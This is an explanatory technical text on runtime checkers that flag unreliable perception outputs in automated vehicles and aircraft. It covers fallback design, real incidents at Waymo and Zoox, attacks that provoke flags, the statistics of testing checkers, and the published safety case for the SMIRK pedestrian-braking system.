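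Together, the checks cut residual hazard almost in half, from 0.202 to 0.105. Dario and colleagues point out that the combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, so the checks catch mostly different errors. But the checks also flag about 41% of all images (0.097 + 0.311), and residual hazard falls largely because the system uses fewer results. Discarding 41% of the images at random would have cut residual hazard to about 0.12. Among the images the system still accepts, the error rate drops only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

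The check on internal features accounts for most of the reduction in the error rate on accepted images. Used alone, it flags 11% of the images and lowers the error rate to 18.1%. Adding the other two checks nearly quadruples the number of flags and lowers the error rate by another 0.4 percentage points.

This is slightly unfair to the position check, which is meant to keep the system within its approved conditions whether or not the detector would have worked outside them. About a fifth of the test images were outside the approach cone. Among the images inside it, the two learned checks together caught 33% of the errors and flagged 24% of the correct results, which is only slightly better than chance.

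The researchers then degraded the same images with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. They left the position data unchanged, so only the two learned checks could react:

| Change to the images | Errors without checks | Images flagged | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fog, weak | 24.2% | 47% | 0.126 | 0.351 |
| Fog, strong | 29.3% | 96% | 0.009 | 0.672 |
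| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 33% | 0.275 | 0.214 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.579 |
| Noise, weak | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0.000 | 0.679 |
| Noise, strong | 81.6% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.184 |

The zeros in the residual hazard column come from flagging nearly everything. This is the right response to strong noise, where the detector was usually wrong, but under weak noise it discards the two thirds of results that were correct. Medium frosted blur is the most worrying case, because the checks flagged a smaller share of the errors than of the correct results. The error rate among accepted images was about 41%, compared with 38.6% for the unchecked detector. The check on internal features also failed under strong noise, where it flagged 46% of the correct results and 6% of the errors.

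Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such images because they are rare in practice. That is reasonable as an average over many flights, but a flight through thick fog would lose nearly every image when the pilots most want help. Fog is outside this system's operational design domain, so the designers did intend foggy images to be rejected. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

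### Choosing a fallback

Suppose that a flagged result is wrong with probability π, that an unhandled error causes an average harm H, and that the fallback prevents this harm but causes an average harm F of its own. Using the fallback is then worthwhile if

$$\pi H > F .$$

In the earlier example of a million frames, only 0.94% of the flags were real, so an unhandled error must be at least 106 times as harmful as the fallback to justify using the fallback on every flag. An emergency stop in traffic may be too dangerous to meet that condition. With all three checks on the runway detector, 24% of the flags are real, so an unhandled error needs to be only about four times as harmful as the fallback.

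For this reason, a system can have several thresholds. A car might keep more distance when the p-value falls below 5%, but brake only when it stays below 0.1% for several frames. For some systems, the least harmful response is not to act. In SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes to avoid hitting pedestrians, a flag cancels the braking.

| Fallback | Time needed | Danger it can create |
|---|---|---|
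| Another sensor | Almost none if it is already running | The cause of the flag may affect it too, or it may lack the information |
| A second model | One more network run | It may make the same error |
| Wider safety margins | Almost none | The vehicle may find no acceptable path and get stuck |
| Slowing | A second or more | Faster traffic behind; obstruction |
| Stopping | About two seconds from 50 km/h | A rear-end collision; a blocked road; errors on restarting |
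| A person | Seconds for an attentive driver, minutes for busy remote staff | A late or uninformed decision; a queue |

The time available to respond to a flagged input can change within a single manoeuvre. An airliner flying at 70 metres a second takes about 77 seconds to cross the approach cone of the runway detector. The pilot has time to switch to other instruments or abandon the landing at the far end of the cone, but only two seconds remain at the near end, 0.08 nautical miles out.

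### Wider margins

In the experiments of Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, the vehicle keeps moving but stays further from obstacles when its perception network is uncertain. The method needs an uncertainty score u(y) for each sensor reading y. On calibration data, it finds the largest ratio between the network's actual error and this score:

$$\varphi = \max_i \frac{|\hat q(y_i) - x_i|}{u(y_i)},$$

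where x_i is the true value and q̂(y_i) the network's estimate. In operation, the controller assumes that the error could be as large as φ u(y). If φ is 3, an uncertainty of 0.1 metres adds a margin of 0.3 metres, and an uncertainty of 1 metre adds 3.

They tried it on a simulated small race car with a laser scanner. The network had learned to locate small round obstacles and then met much larger squares, triangles and stars. Each version made 1,000 runs:

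| Version | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No margin for perception error | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margins from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margins from an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

SCOD estimates uncertainty from a single trained network by comparing its sensitivity to the new input with its sensitivity to the training data. The ensemble uses the disagreement among several networks. The ensemble detected unfamiliar inputs better, with an AUROC of 0.997 compared with 0.956, but it made the car far less useful. Its uncertainty rose so much on unfamiliar shapes that the margins often left no way past the obstacle, and the car got stuck in two thirds of the runs. A developer who compared only AUROC would still have chosen the ensemble.

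With SCOD, the car avoided collisions even though the assumed error covered the true distance error only about 21% of the time. The margins were large enough for these obstacles, but other shapes or a narrower track might give a different result. The method is also sensitive to a few odd calibration examples. Yun and Azizan normally remove examples with unusual uncertainty scores, and when they kept these examples, the car got stuck in 71.7% of runs instead of 3.9%.

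### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping a car as a precaution can cause an accident. In April 2024, a Zoox test vehicle in San Francisco wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle weaving through traffic behind it. The vehicle braked unnecessarily hard and the motorcycle hit it from behind, according to a recall document published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

Restarting is a separate hazard. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox describes a fault in which a stationary or barely moving vehicle could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. A fallback that stops the car therefore needs a rule for starting again. The absence of a flag is not enough if the checker and the main model have both stopped detecting the person.

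Some places are also bad for stopping regardless of traffic, such as a railway crossing, a tunnel or the path of a fire engine. A system that stops on every serious flag needs enough working perception to reach a better place without relying on the camera that caused the flag.

### Asking a person

Remote staff can resolve a scene that no onboard model handles well, if few vehicles request help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff and wait for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

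Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests began to rise well above the usual volume at about 5 pm, and the company suspended the service 55 minutes later. It recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

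Waymo doesn't state what triggers a request, and the requests may not come from a separate checker. But any fallback that relies on people will be understaffed if staffing is based on the average number of flags and a single cause produces flags everywhere. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car sends one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, so seven operators are just enough. If one event makes every car send ten requests an hour, the company needs 67. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges and a way to tell its cars that a whole area has lost power, which should reduce the number of requests they send.

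An older case from medicine shows how refusals affect people. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied a Google system that screened retinal photographs for a diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system refused 393 of 1,838 images (21%) because it rated their quality too poor to grade. Many clinics took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly, so the images were worse than those the developers had planned for.

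The fallback was a referral to a specialist. For some patients this meant a long journey and a day without pay, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong in the photograph. Nurses retook images to avoid this, which slowed the clinic down. The number of refusals doesn't show how many of those images the model would have graded correctly, so it isn't enough to tell whether the threshold was too strict. The team later had eye specialists review refused images together with the patients' records before deciding on a referral. This made the fallback less burdensome without changing the threshold, which is often easier than improving the checker.

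### Flags that an attacker provokes

An attacker who wants to disable a vehicle doesn't have to deceive the main model. It is enough to make the input look strange, and for a checker based on activation ranges, this can mean pushing a single neuron out of its range. The conformal limit gives no protection, since the attacker's images don't come from the same source as the calibration images. In the notation used earlier for misses, the relevant rate is

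$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf 1\{m \text{ flags } x+\delta\}\Big],$$

and it can be close to 1 for a checker whose false-alarm rate on ordinary images is 1%.

Cai and Koutsoukos ran a second test that illustrates this, although they designed it to show successful detection. They simulated black lines painted on the road to mislead a network that steers a car. The lines caused a crash in 69 of 105 runs, and the checkers flagged all 105, which is a good result against an attacker who ignores the checker. But the flag would also have triggered the fallback in the 36 runs without a crash, so someone who only wanted to stop cars wouldn't need lines that cause crashes.

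Attackers can also force the fallback when a detector has a guarantee against attacks. For certified images, a patch detector such as HiCert guarantees either a correct label or a flag, so a patch that changes the label always triggers the fallback. Where stopping is dangerous, a defence that recovers the correct label, such as PatchCleanser, is better than one that only detects the patch, if its loss of accuracy is tolerable.

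If the system ignores the checker after too many flags in a row, an attacker could provoke flags until that happens and then launch the real attack. Switching to another sensor is safer, unless the attacker can reach that sensor as well. For example, someone who can already send a drone false GPS signals would benefit from getting its camera flagged, because the drone would then rely on GPS.

A more promising approach is to limit the disruption an attacker can cause by triggering a flag. A car that slows down and passes the suspicious object with a wide margin loses a few seconds, while one that stops until a remote operator answers may block the street. Engineers can test this by allowing an attacker one printed sticker and measuring how long it keeps the vehicle in its fallback mode.

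### Checking layers in vehicles on the road

Developers of automated vehicles now describe checking layers as a standard part of their designs. Most of these layers check the planned path instead of the perception result. This should reduce needless flags, because a perception error that doesn't affect the path won't raise one. But the layer can recognise a dangerous path only if it has its own correct information about what is on the road.

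Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has such a layer. Zoox (2026) describes an independent collision check that uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the main system's planned path is safe or whether to intervene. The Next Web (2026) reports that it can veto a path. According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Software Engineer* (2026), the system runs parallel to the main AI and combines interpretable geometric algorithms with deep learning, under tight limits on computing power. It is therefore partly a learned checker, and some of its errors may coincide with the main system's.

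Zoox estimates the vehicle's total risk and compares it with human crash data. The company has checked its predictions against about three million miles of driving, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Axios notes that the framework reflects Zoox's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification. The Next Web found that Zoox doesn't give its fleet's current safety figure. Even a good figure for the whole vehicle wouldn't show how many crashes the collision check prevented.

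Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate, AI-based layer that checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The company calls this layer independent, but according to its earlier *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the same large model that generates paths also generates "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer on the car relies on those signals, a pedestrian the model fails to detect could be missing from both the plan and the check. Neither document specifies how much the path generator and the checking layer share.

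Waymo also reports that its cars have had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That is strong evidence for the complete system, including its sensors, maps and remote staff. It doesn't show how much the checking layer contributes, because Waymo gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for that layer and no comparison with the layer switched off.

The chipmaker NVIDIA sells the Halos safety system to other manufacturers. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* states that Halos pairs the company's Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. A diagram in NVIDIA's product brief shows a single large driving model alongside a conventional system with separate perception, prediction and planning, as well as boxes for anomalies, safety guardrails and a fallback plan. NVIDIA publishes no error rates with these boxes. This design resembles the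 second-model fallback in the table above, and its value depends on how often the conventional system also fails on inputs where the large model fails.

A vehicle with a collision check still needs a check on its input. According to NHTSA, Zoox recalled the software on 105 robotaxis in 2026 because it might fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. Smoke may hide an obstacle from every camera on the car, and a collision check that receives the same images can accept a path through it. To respond in time, the vehicle has to detect that it can no longer see far enough for its speed.

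## Test the checker and work out what the tests show

Engineers can test a checker on only a sample of the situations in which it will be used. What they can conclude depends on how they chose the sample, how large it is and how much the developers already knew about the sample.

### From recordings to driving

A test programme starts with ordinary recordings that neither the main model's developers nor the checker's have seen. Hodge and colleagues describe the usual arrangement for a single model, in which the developers get only the training data and independent testers verify the result on a separate set. With a checker, this separation has to cover both teams. If the main model trained on some of the test images, it makes unusually few errors on them. If the checker's developers used them to set a threshold, the false-alarm rate looks better than it is. Results on an unseen set support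 a claim about the detection and false-alarm rates on similar inputs.

A random split of video frames puts near-copies of the training images into the test set, so testers have to put each drive entirely in one set or the other, as Dario and colleagues did with runways. Reusing a sealed test set also makes its results less reliable. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a checker on the same set, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck. There is then about a 64% chance that at least one will pass, so the team needs fresh data to test the winner.

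The next test uses kinds of unfamiliar input that nobody used in tuning. Passing it supports the claim that the checker can flag these kinds without having seen them, and gives some reason to hope that it will cope with others. Each kind has to be entirely new, because a checker tuned on light fog has already been exposed to something like heavy fog. The testers might hold back smoke, a cracked lens and animals on the road, and keep the list secret. Public collections of supposedly unfamiliar images can also contain familiar ones. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) found the same photograph in ImageNet and in Places, a collection that researchers commonly treat as unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet. A checker that correctly accepts this photograph would be marked wrong.

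Testers may also favour disturbances that are easy to add with software. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues ask for tests of every threat that the safety analysis identified. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues (2021) tested three checkers on 79 datasets covering new classes, noise, anomalies, shifted conditions and attacks, and found them no more accurate than a checker that decided at random.

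The main model's natural errors are the most valuable evidence, since the required detection rate is the share of these errors that the checker must detect. Testers find them by labelling operational recordings and comparing the labels with the main model's results. Shortcuts in this search can bias the sample. If testers look only at cases the checker flagged, the measured detection rate will be 100% however well the checker works. If they rely on reports from safety drivers, they find only the errors that a person noticed. If they look for disagreements with a larger network, they miss the errors that both networks make, which the checker may well miss too.

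Labelling a checker's decisions as correct or incorrect is harder when the checker can intervene. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends setting a rule in advance for what counts as a correct decision, without using the checker's own score. If the checker let the car continue, the recording shows whether that was safe. If the checker made the car brake, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so the testers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The reconstruction depends on a model of how other road users would have reacted, and that model may be wrong.

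A good average can hide a condition in which the checker hardly works, such as low sun on a wet road. Testers therefore collect separate subsets for rare conditions inside the operational design domain. Each subset supports a claim only about its own condition and needs enough errors to do so. Testers must define the subsets before they see any results, or they could draw the boundaries to suit the checker. They must also weight each subset by how often its condition occurs before they average the results.

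The programme ends with closed-loop trials, in which the vehicle acts on the checker's decision and its actions change the next camera images. Because these trials include the fallback, they can provide evidence that a flag leads to a safe outcome in time. Tuning the checker on the test routes would make the results unreliable. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which adds a monitor and a recovery procedure to existing driving programs, avoids this by evaluating the monitor on 160 simulated routes that were not used to calibrate it.

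Even 160 routes are a small sample. If a system completed them all without an accident, its testers could claim with 95% confidence only that it has accidents on fewer than about 1.9% of such routes. Running each route several times would reduce the noise but not add new routes.

### How many errors the checker must catch

The 1.9% comes from a formula that also gives the sample size for a checker. Suppose a checker misses a share p of the main model's errors. The probability that it catches n independent errors in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose a confidence level C and ask for a record so long that a checker with miss rate p would achieve it with a probability of at most 1 − C:

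$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

The inequality reverses because ln(1 − p) is negative. For 95% confidence and a miss rate of 1%, the fraction is 298.1, so the checker must catch 299 errors without a miss. For a miss rate of 0.1%, it must catch 2,995. When p is small, n is roughly 3/p.

The 95% describes the test, not the particular checker. If the miss rate were 1% or more, at most 5% of such tests would end without a miss. To say that this checker is 95% likely to be good enough, an assessor would also need to have judged, before the test, how good it was likely to be.

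If the test plan allows one miss, the condition becomes

$$(1-p)^n + n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} \le 1-C ,$$

and the testers need 473 errors for the 1% claim or about 4,740 for the 0.1% claim. A team that planned for 299 errors and then saw one miss can claim only a miss rate below about 1.6%. It can't rescue the original claim by adding another 174 errors and hoping for no further misses. A checker with a miss rate of exactly 1% would then have two ways to pass, and its chance of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.6%. If the developers repair the checker after the miss, they have a new checker and need new errors to test it on.

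Many checkers that meet the requirement also fail the test. A checker with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 errors. To have a 90% chance, a checker would need a true miss rate of about 0.035%.

All these figures are for independent errors. If the main model misses the same pedestrian in 40 consecutive frames, that is closer to one error than to 40. Dario and colleagues' 2,212 test images, for example, show only 79 runways. Catching every error on all 79 would at most support the claim that a checker misses errors on fewer than 3.7% of similar runways.

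### Testing the parts or the whole

Collecting natural errors takes a lot of labelled data if the main model is good. If it errs once in 10,000 inputs, finding 299 errors takes about 3 million labelled inputs. If the checker catches all 299, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of the model's errors, so undetected errors occur in fewer than one in a million inputs.

The testers could instead ignore the two parts and count only joint failures, in which the main model is wrong and the checker accepts. To show that these occur on fewer than one input in a million, the same formula requires 2,995,731 inputs without a joint failure. That is again about 3 million:

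| Claim, at 95% confidence | Required record without a joint failure | Labelled inputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Checker misses fewer than 1% of errors | 299 errors | 3 million |
| Joint failures below one in a million | 2,995,731 inputs | 3 million |
| Checker misses fewer than 0.1% of errors | 2,995 errors | 30 million |
| Joint failures below one in ten million | about 30 million inputs | 30 million |

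The match also holds for figures other than one in 10,000. With an error rate e and a target miss rate q, testers need about 3/q errors, which take about 3/(qe) inputs to find. Directly testing the corresponding limit on joint failures, qe, also takes about 3/(qe) inputs. The two tests could use the same recordings, and a single accepted error would cause both to fail. Testing the parts separately helps developers understand where the errors come from, but it does not reduce the labelling.

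A camera taking 10 frames a second records 3 million frames in 83 hours. But if only one frame every ten seconds counts as a new input, recording 3 million inputs takes about 8,300 hours. Labelling them at a minute each would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

Testers can avoid this by manufacturing errors. They might add fog or glare to images until the main model fails, and collect 299 errors in a day. The result applies to natural errors only if the checker catches them as often as manufactured ones. Suppose the manufactured errors represent 80% of the natural ones, and the checker's miss rate on the other 20% is unknown. In the worst case it misses all of those, so its overall miss rate could be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 20%, or 20.8%. The limit on joint failures then rises from one in a million to about 21 in a million.

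Assuming independence saves even more effort. If the checker is a second detector and the system flags any disagreement, testers could use 2,995 inputs to show that each detector errs on fewer than one in a thousand. Multiplying the two limits gives a joint failure rate below one in a million, using a thousandth of the data needed to show this directly. But if the two detectors make the same errors, the true joint failure rate could be close to one in a thousand.

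More testing may not reveal that failures were wrongly assumed to be independent. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers programs that each fail with a probability of 10⁻⁵ an hour. If two of them fail independently, they fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ an hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷ an hour, a century of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and engineers might think this confirms a figure that is a thousand times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that, without independence, joint failures have to be measured directly.

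Concentrating on difficult conditions needs neither assumption, but it reduces labelling only for claims about those conditions. Suppose half of the main model's errors occur in the 1% of inputs with low sun, which testers can find from the time and the car's heading without labelling anything. The error rate there is 0.5%, so about 60,000 labelled inputs yield 299 errors. The other half of the errors are spread over the remaining inputs at about one in 20,000, so finding 299 of those takes nearly 6 million labelled inputs.

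### Unfamiliar inputs and attackers

The bound applies to the population from which the testers drew their sample. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats the conditions of use as part of a claim, not a qualification added afterwards. For ordinary driving in a given city, the population exists and recorded trips are a sample of it. "Unfamiliar inputs" have no agreed population, because nobody has a list of everything absent from the training data or knows how often each item would occur. If a checker catches 99% of the errors on animals and 60% of those on foreign signs, its combined detection rate can be anywhere between 60% and 99%, depending on the proportion of each kind of error.

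Testers can still make a claim about a specific kind of input. For example, "smoke from real fires, dense enough to hide a car at 30 metres" is defined well enough to sample. If the checker catches all 299 independent errors in a sample of such smoke, testers can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of errors in such smoke.

Testers can also sample the kinds of unfamiliar input. Suppose the hazard analysis lists several hundred kinds, and the testers draw 59 at random. If the checker passes the test for all 59, they can claim at 95% confidence that it would pass for more than 95% of the list. The claim gives common and very rare hazards equal weight, and it doesn't cover kinds that nobody thought to list.

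The direct test of joint failures does not require a definition of "unfamiliar". Three million operational inputs include unfamiliar ones as often as the car met them, and any error that the checker accepts counts as a joint failure. The test can't cover things that appear on the road later, such as a new type of scooter.

Random sampling gives almost no protection against an attacker. Suppose testers simulate 3 million random stickers and none gets a wrong reading past the checker. They can then claim that fewer than one design in a million succeeds. But a sticker made of 100 by 100 black or white squares has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible designs, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, so up to 10³⁰⁰⁴ of them could still work. An attacker who has the weights of both networks searches for one of these instead of drawing designs at random.

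*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* favors measuring the proportion of small alterations that cause an error, rather than whether any does, because every application has some acceptable level of risk. This is sensible for camera noise, which nobody chooses in order to cause errors. For deliberate attacks, the relevant evidence is an attack search adapted to the checker, or a mathematical guarantee. The paper also distinguishes assessment testing, which estimates a failure rate, from debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible. An attack search is a debug test, so adding its successes to the errors from ordinary driving would not give a valid failure rate for either ordinary driving or attacks.

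### How well benchmark results carry over

Developers often choose a checker by its rank on a public benchmark. De la Jara and colleagues examined this practice using seven checkers based on vision-language models and 17 collections of familiar images. They set the thresholds to accept 95% of the familiar images. At those thresholds, every checker accepted more than 80% of the unfamiliar images for at least one collection.

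The checkers' ranking also changed between image collections. A checker that uses negative texts beat a simpler one by 13 percentage points on ImageNet but lost to it by 38 on handwritten digits, apparently because its word list suits the everyday objects in ImageNet. Changing only the vision-language model changed which checker did best in 7 of 13 comparisons. De la Jara and colleagues recommend reporting each checker's worst result and retesting it whenever the images or the underlying model change.

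Results on recordings can also differ from results in driving. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared driving networks' errors on recorded data with how well the same networks drove in a simulator, and found an even weaker correlation than earlier studies had. They point out that recordings contain few dangerous moments, and that the same error can be harmless on an empty road but cause a crash beside another car. Small errors can also build up in a closed loop. Giving more weight to errors where the network was uncertain improved the correlation by over 13%.

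*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a more favourable result. The overall score on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recordings, ranked eight driving programs in nearly the same order as a closed-loop benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. NAVSIM may have predicted closed-loop results better than simple error measures because it simulates a short stretch of driving from each recording. But its collision score correlated much less with closed-loop success (0.45) than its progress score did (0.83). Some programs scored well on recordings by being cautious, then lost points in the closed loop for driving too slowly.

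Eight programs are a small sample, and both studies concern driving programs rather than checkers. Checkers pose a similar problem, because every flag changes what the vehicle does next. In the simulated street described earlier, the checker looked much better when scored on the detector's errors than on accidents. There is less evidence about how well simulator results predict results on the road. Aich and colleagues tested their uncertainty weighting on a small remote-controlled car, where it improved the correlation even more than in simulation.

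### Proving very low failure rates

Some systems have to be far safer than one failure in a million inputs. Butler and Finelli of NASA describe an aircraft system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, or 114 years even with 10,000 copies.

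Extrapolating from past improvement doesn't help much. Reliability growth models predict a program's failure rate from how the rate fell as programmers removed earlier bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a real program and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the model predicted a low enough rate. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, add that the latest change to a system may break the trend, and nobody would know until the next failure.

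In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion about software in general. A record without failures is weak evidence of high reliability. If an assessor considers every failure rate equally plausible beforehand and then sees a system run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is only one half. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

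Assessors usually have evidence about the design and earlier tests, and Bayesian inference can combine this with the test record. But it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of possible failure rates, and few engineers can justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less prior information. It developed from work such as *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011).

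In the version of Zhao, Robu and colleagues, the assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test. For a record of n miles without a failure, this worst case puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε and the rest just above the limit p that the assessor wants to establish. The confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then at least

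$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n} .$$

They apply this to fatal accidents. Human drivers in the US had about 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, and the manufacturer's goal is a car a hundred times safer. To show at 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, the zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who was 90% sure beforehand that the car met its goal needs only 69 million, while one who was 10% sure needs 476 million.

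The 90% assessor needs fewer miles because of the prior belief. Before the first mile, this assessor was already at least 90% confident that the car was as safe as human drivers, and the 69 million miles only raise that confidence to 95%. No amount of driving without a fatality would support a claim stricter than this goal.

The same formula works for a checker and its main model together. If the assessor is 90% sure that joint failures occur on no more than one input in 100 million, then 755,000 inputs without a joint failure are enough to support the one-in-a-million claim, instead of 3 million. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the claim requires 5.2 million such inputs.

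It is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence in a learned checker. Zhao, Robu and colleagues suggest basing such confidence on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A record on public benchmarks is a much weaker basis because the rankings carry over poorly. The method therefore helps most when a simple guard backs up the learned parts.

Failures also add many miles to the testing this method requires. Suppose one fatality has occurred and the aim is to show a rate below 4.12 per billion miles. The assessor who started at 90% needs 3.88 billion miles in total. Someone who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion.

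*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 follow-up, warns that naive attempts at caution can produce overconfidence. Salako and Muhammad demonstrate this for a checker that either allows or stops an action. After a long record without errors, their assessor is 95% confident that the combined rate of misses and false alarms is below a chosen limit. Then the checker makes one wrong decision. In one of their examples, an assessor who knows which type of failure it was, and has evidence of a small minimum rate for each type, needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows only that something went wrong needs about a thousandth as many, so having less information leads to a more optimistic result.

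If the evidence sets a minimum only for the total failure rate, the assessor who knows the type of failure can never regain 95% confidence. In the worst case, this assessor believes that a good checker almost never fails in that way, so a single failure of that type is overwhelming evidence that the checker is not good. Salako and Muhammad chose the numbers for illustration, but the effect is a good reason to record misses and false alarms separately.

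They also examine the case where the assessor doubts that successive decisions are independent. Confidence rises at first as correct decisions accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero, because easy conditions become a more likely explanation for a very long error-free record than a good checker. Driving more miles on the same quiet roads doesn't rule out that explanation, so testers also need records of the conditions in which the checker made its decisions.

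## Make the safety argument and keep it valid

Test results alone don't show that a vehicle is safe enough to use. The developer also has to explain, in a safety case that an assessor can examine, why those results, the design and the conditions of use together show that the risk is acceptable. Developers rarely publish complete safety cases for learned components, but Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) did so for SMIRK, the experimental pedestrian-braking system mentioned earlier. They published *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* along with the software and 185 gigabytes of simulated images.

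### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK is designed to help a driver on a country road by braking at full force when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. It runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against putting it in a real car.

SMIRK's developers, a group of Swedish companies and researchers, identified two hazards. If SMIRK fails to brake for a pedestrian, the pedestrian may well die, although an attentive driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for something else, such as a traffic cone, the result can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The developers call this second hazard ghost braking. SMIRK must therefore brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers use a pedestrian detector to recognize when braking is needed and a checker that rejects objects unlike the training data to prevent ghost braking.

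A radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. When this falls below four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to the detector, a small version of YOLOv5. If the detector finds no pedestrian, the car doesn't brake. If it finds one, SMIRK crops the image to the detector's box, stretches the crop to the average proportions of a pedestrian, and passes it to an autoencoder. The checker flags the object if the mean squared reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. A rule engine then applies common-sense tests, such as rejecting a pedestrian who appears to be in midair. The car brakes only if the object passes every stage.

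The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This looked promising for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a strange object took up too little of the picture to raise the reconstruction error much. They set the threshold to flag roughly as many validation images as actually showed something other than a pedestrian. They also switched the autoencoder off for objects less than 10 metres away. At that range it couldn't reliably tell a cylinder from a person, probably because few training images showed people so close.

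The simulator included eight human figures and five basic shapes. The developers trained the networks on three of the figures and kept a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid for the final verification. Engineers from Infotiv, a project partner, carried out this verification and had no part in developing the detector.

### What the checker changed

The verification produced these counts for images within 80 metres:

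| Result | Detector alone | Detector and checker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pedestrian found | 151,976 | 149,214 |
| Pedestrian overlooked or rejected | 210 | 2,972 |
| False detection | 330 | 23 |

The checker rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a person. It cut false detections from 0.21% of images to 0.015%, an improvement SMIRK needed to meet its 0.1% limit. But the checker also discarded 2,762 correct detections, nine for every false detection it removed.

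The construction worker, the only man among the verification figures, accounts for 2,546 of these 2,762 lost detections. The checker rejected him in about 8% of his images within 50 metres, probably because his clothes looked least like those in the training images. This matters because a car is quite likely to meet a construction worker standing in the road. The problem is not visible in the average across all three figures, because SMIRK failed to recognise the pedestrian in only 3.2% of images within 50 metres, well below its limit of 7%. Borg and colleagues name children as the weakest group, but SMIRK's problems with children occur mostly beyond 80 metres, outside its operational design domain.

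One requirement also doesn't match its test. It allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain more than one image in which SMIRK fails to recognise the pedestrian. The share was 0.13% for the detector alone and 2.3% for the detector with the checker. The results table uses a limit of 3%, so SMIRK passes the test but fails the requirement as written. An assessor would have to find out which limit the developers intended before accepting this evidence.

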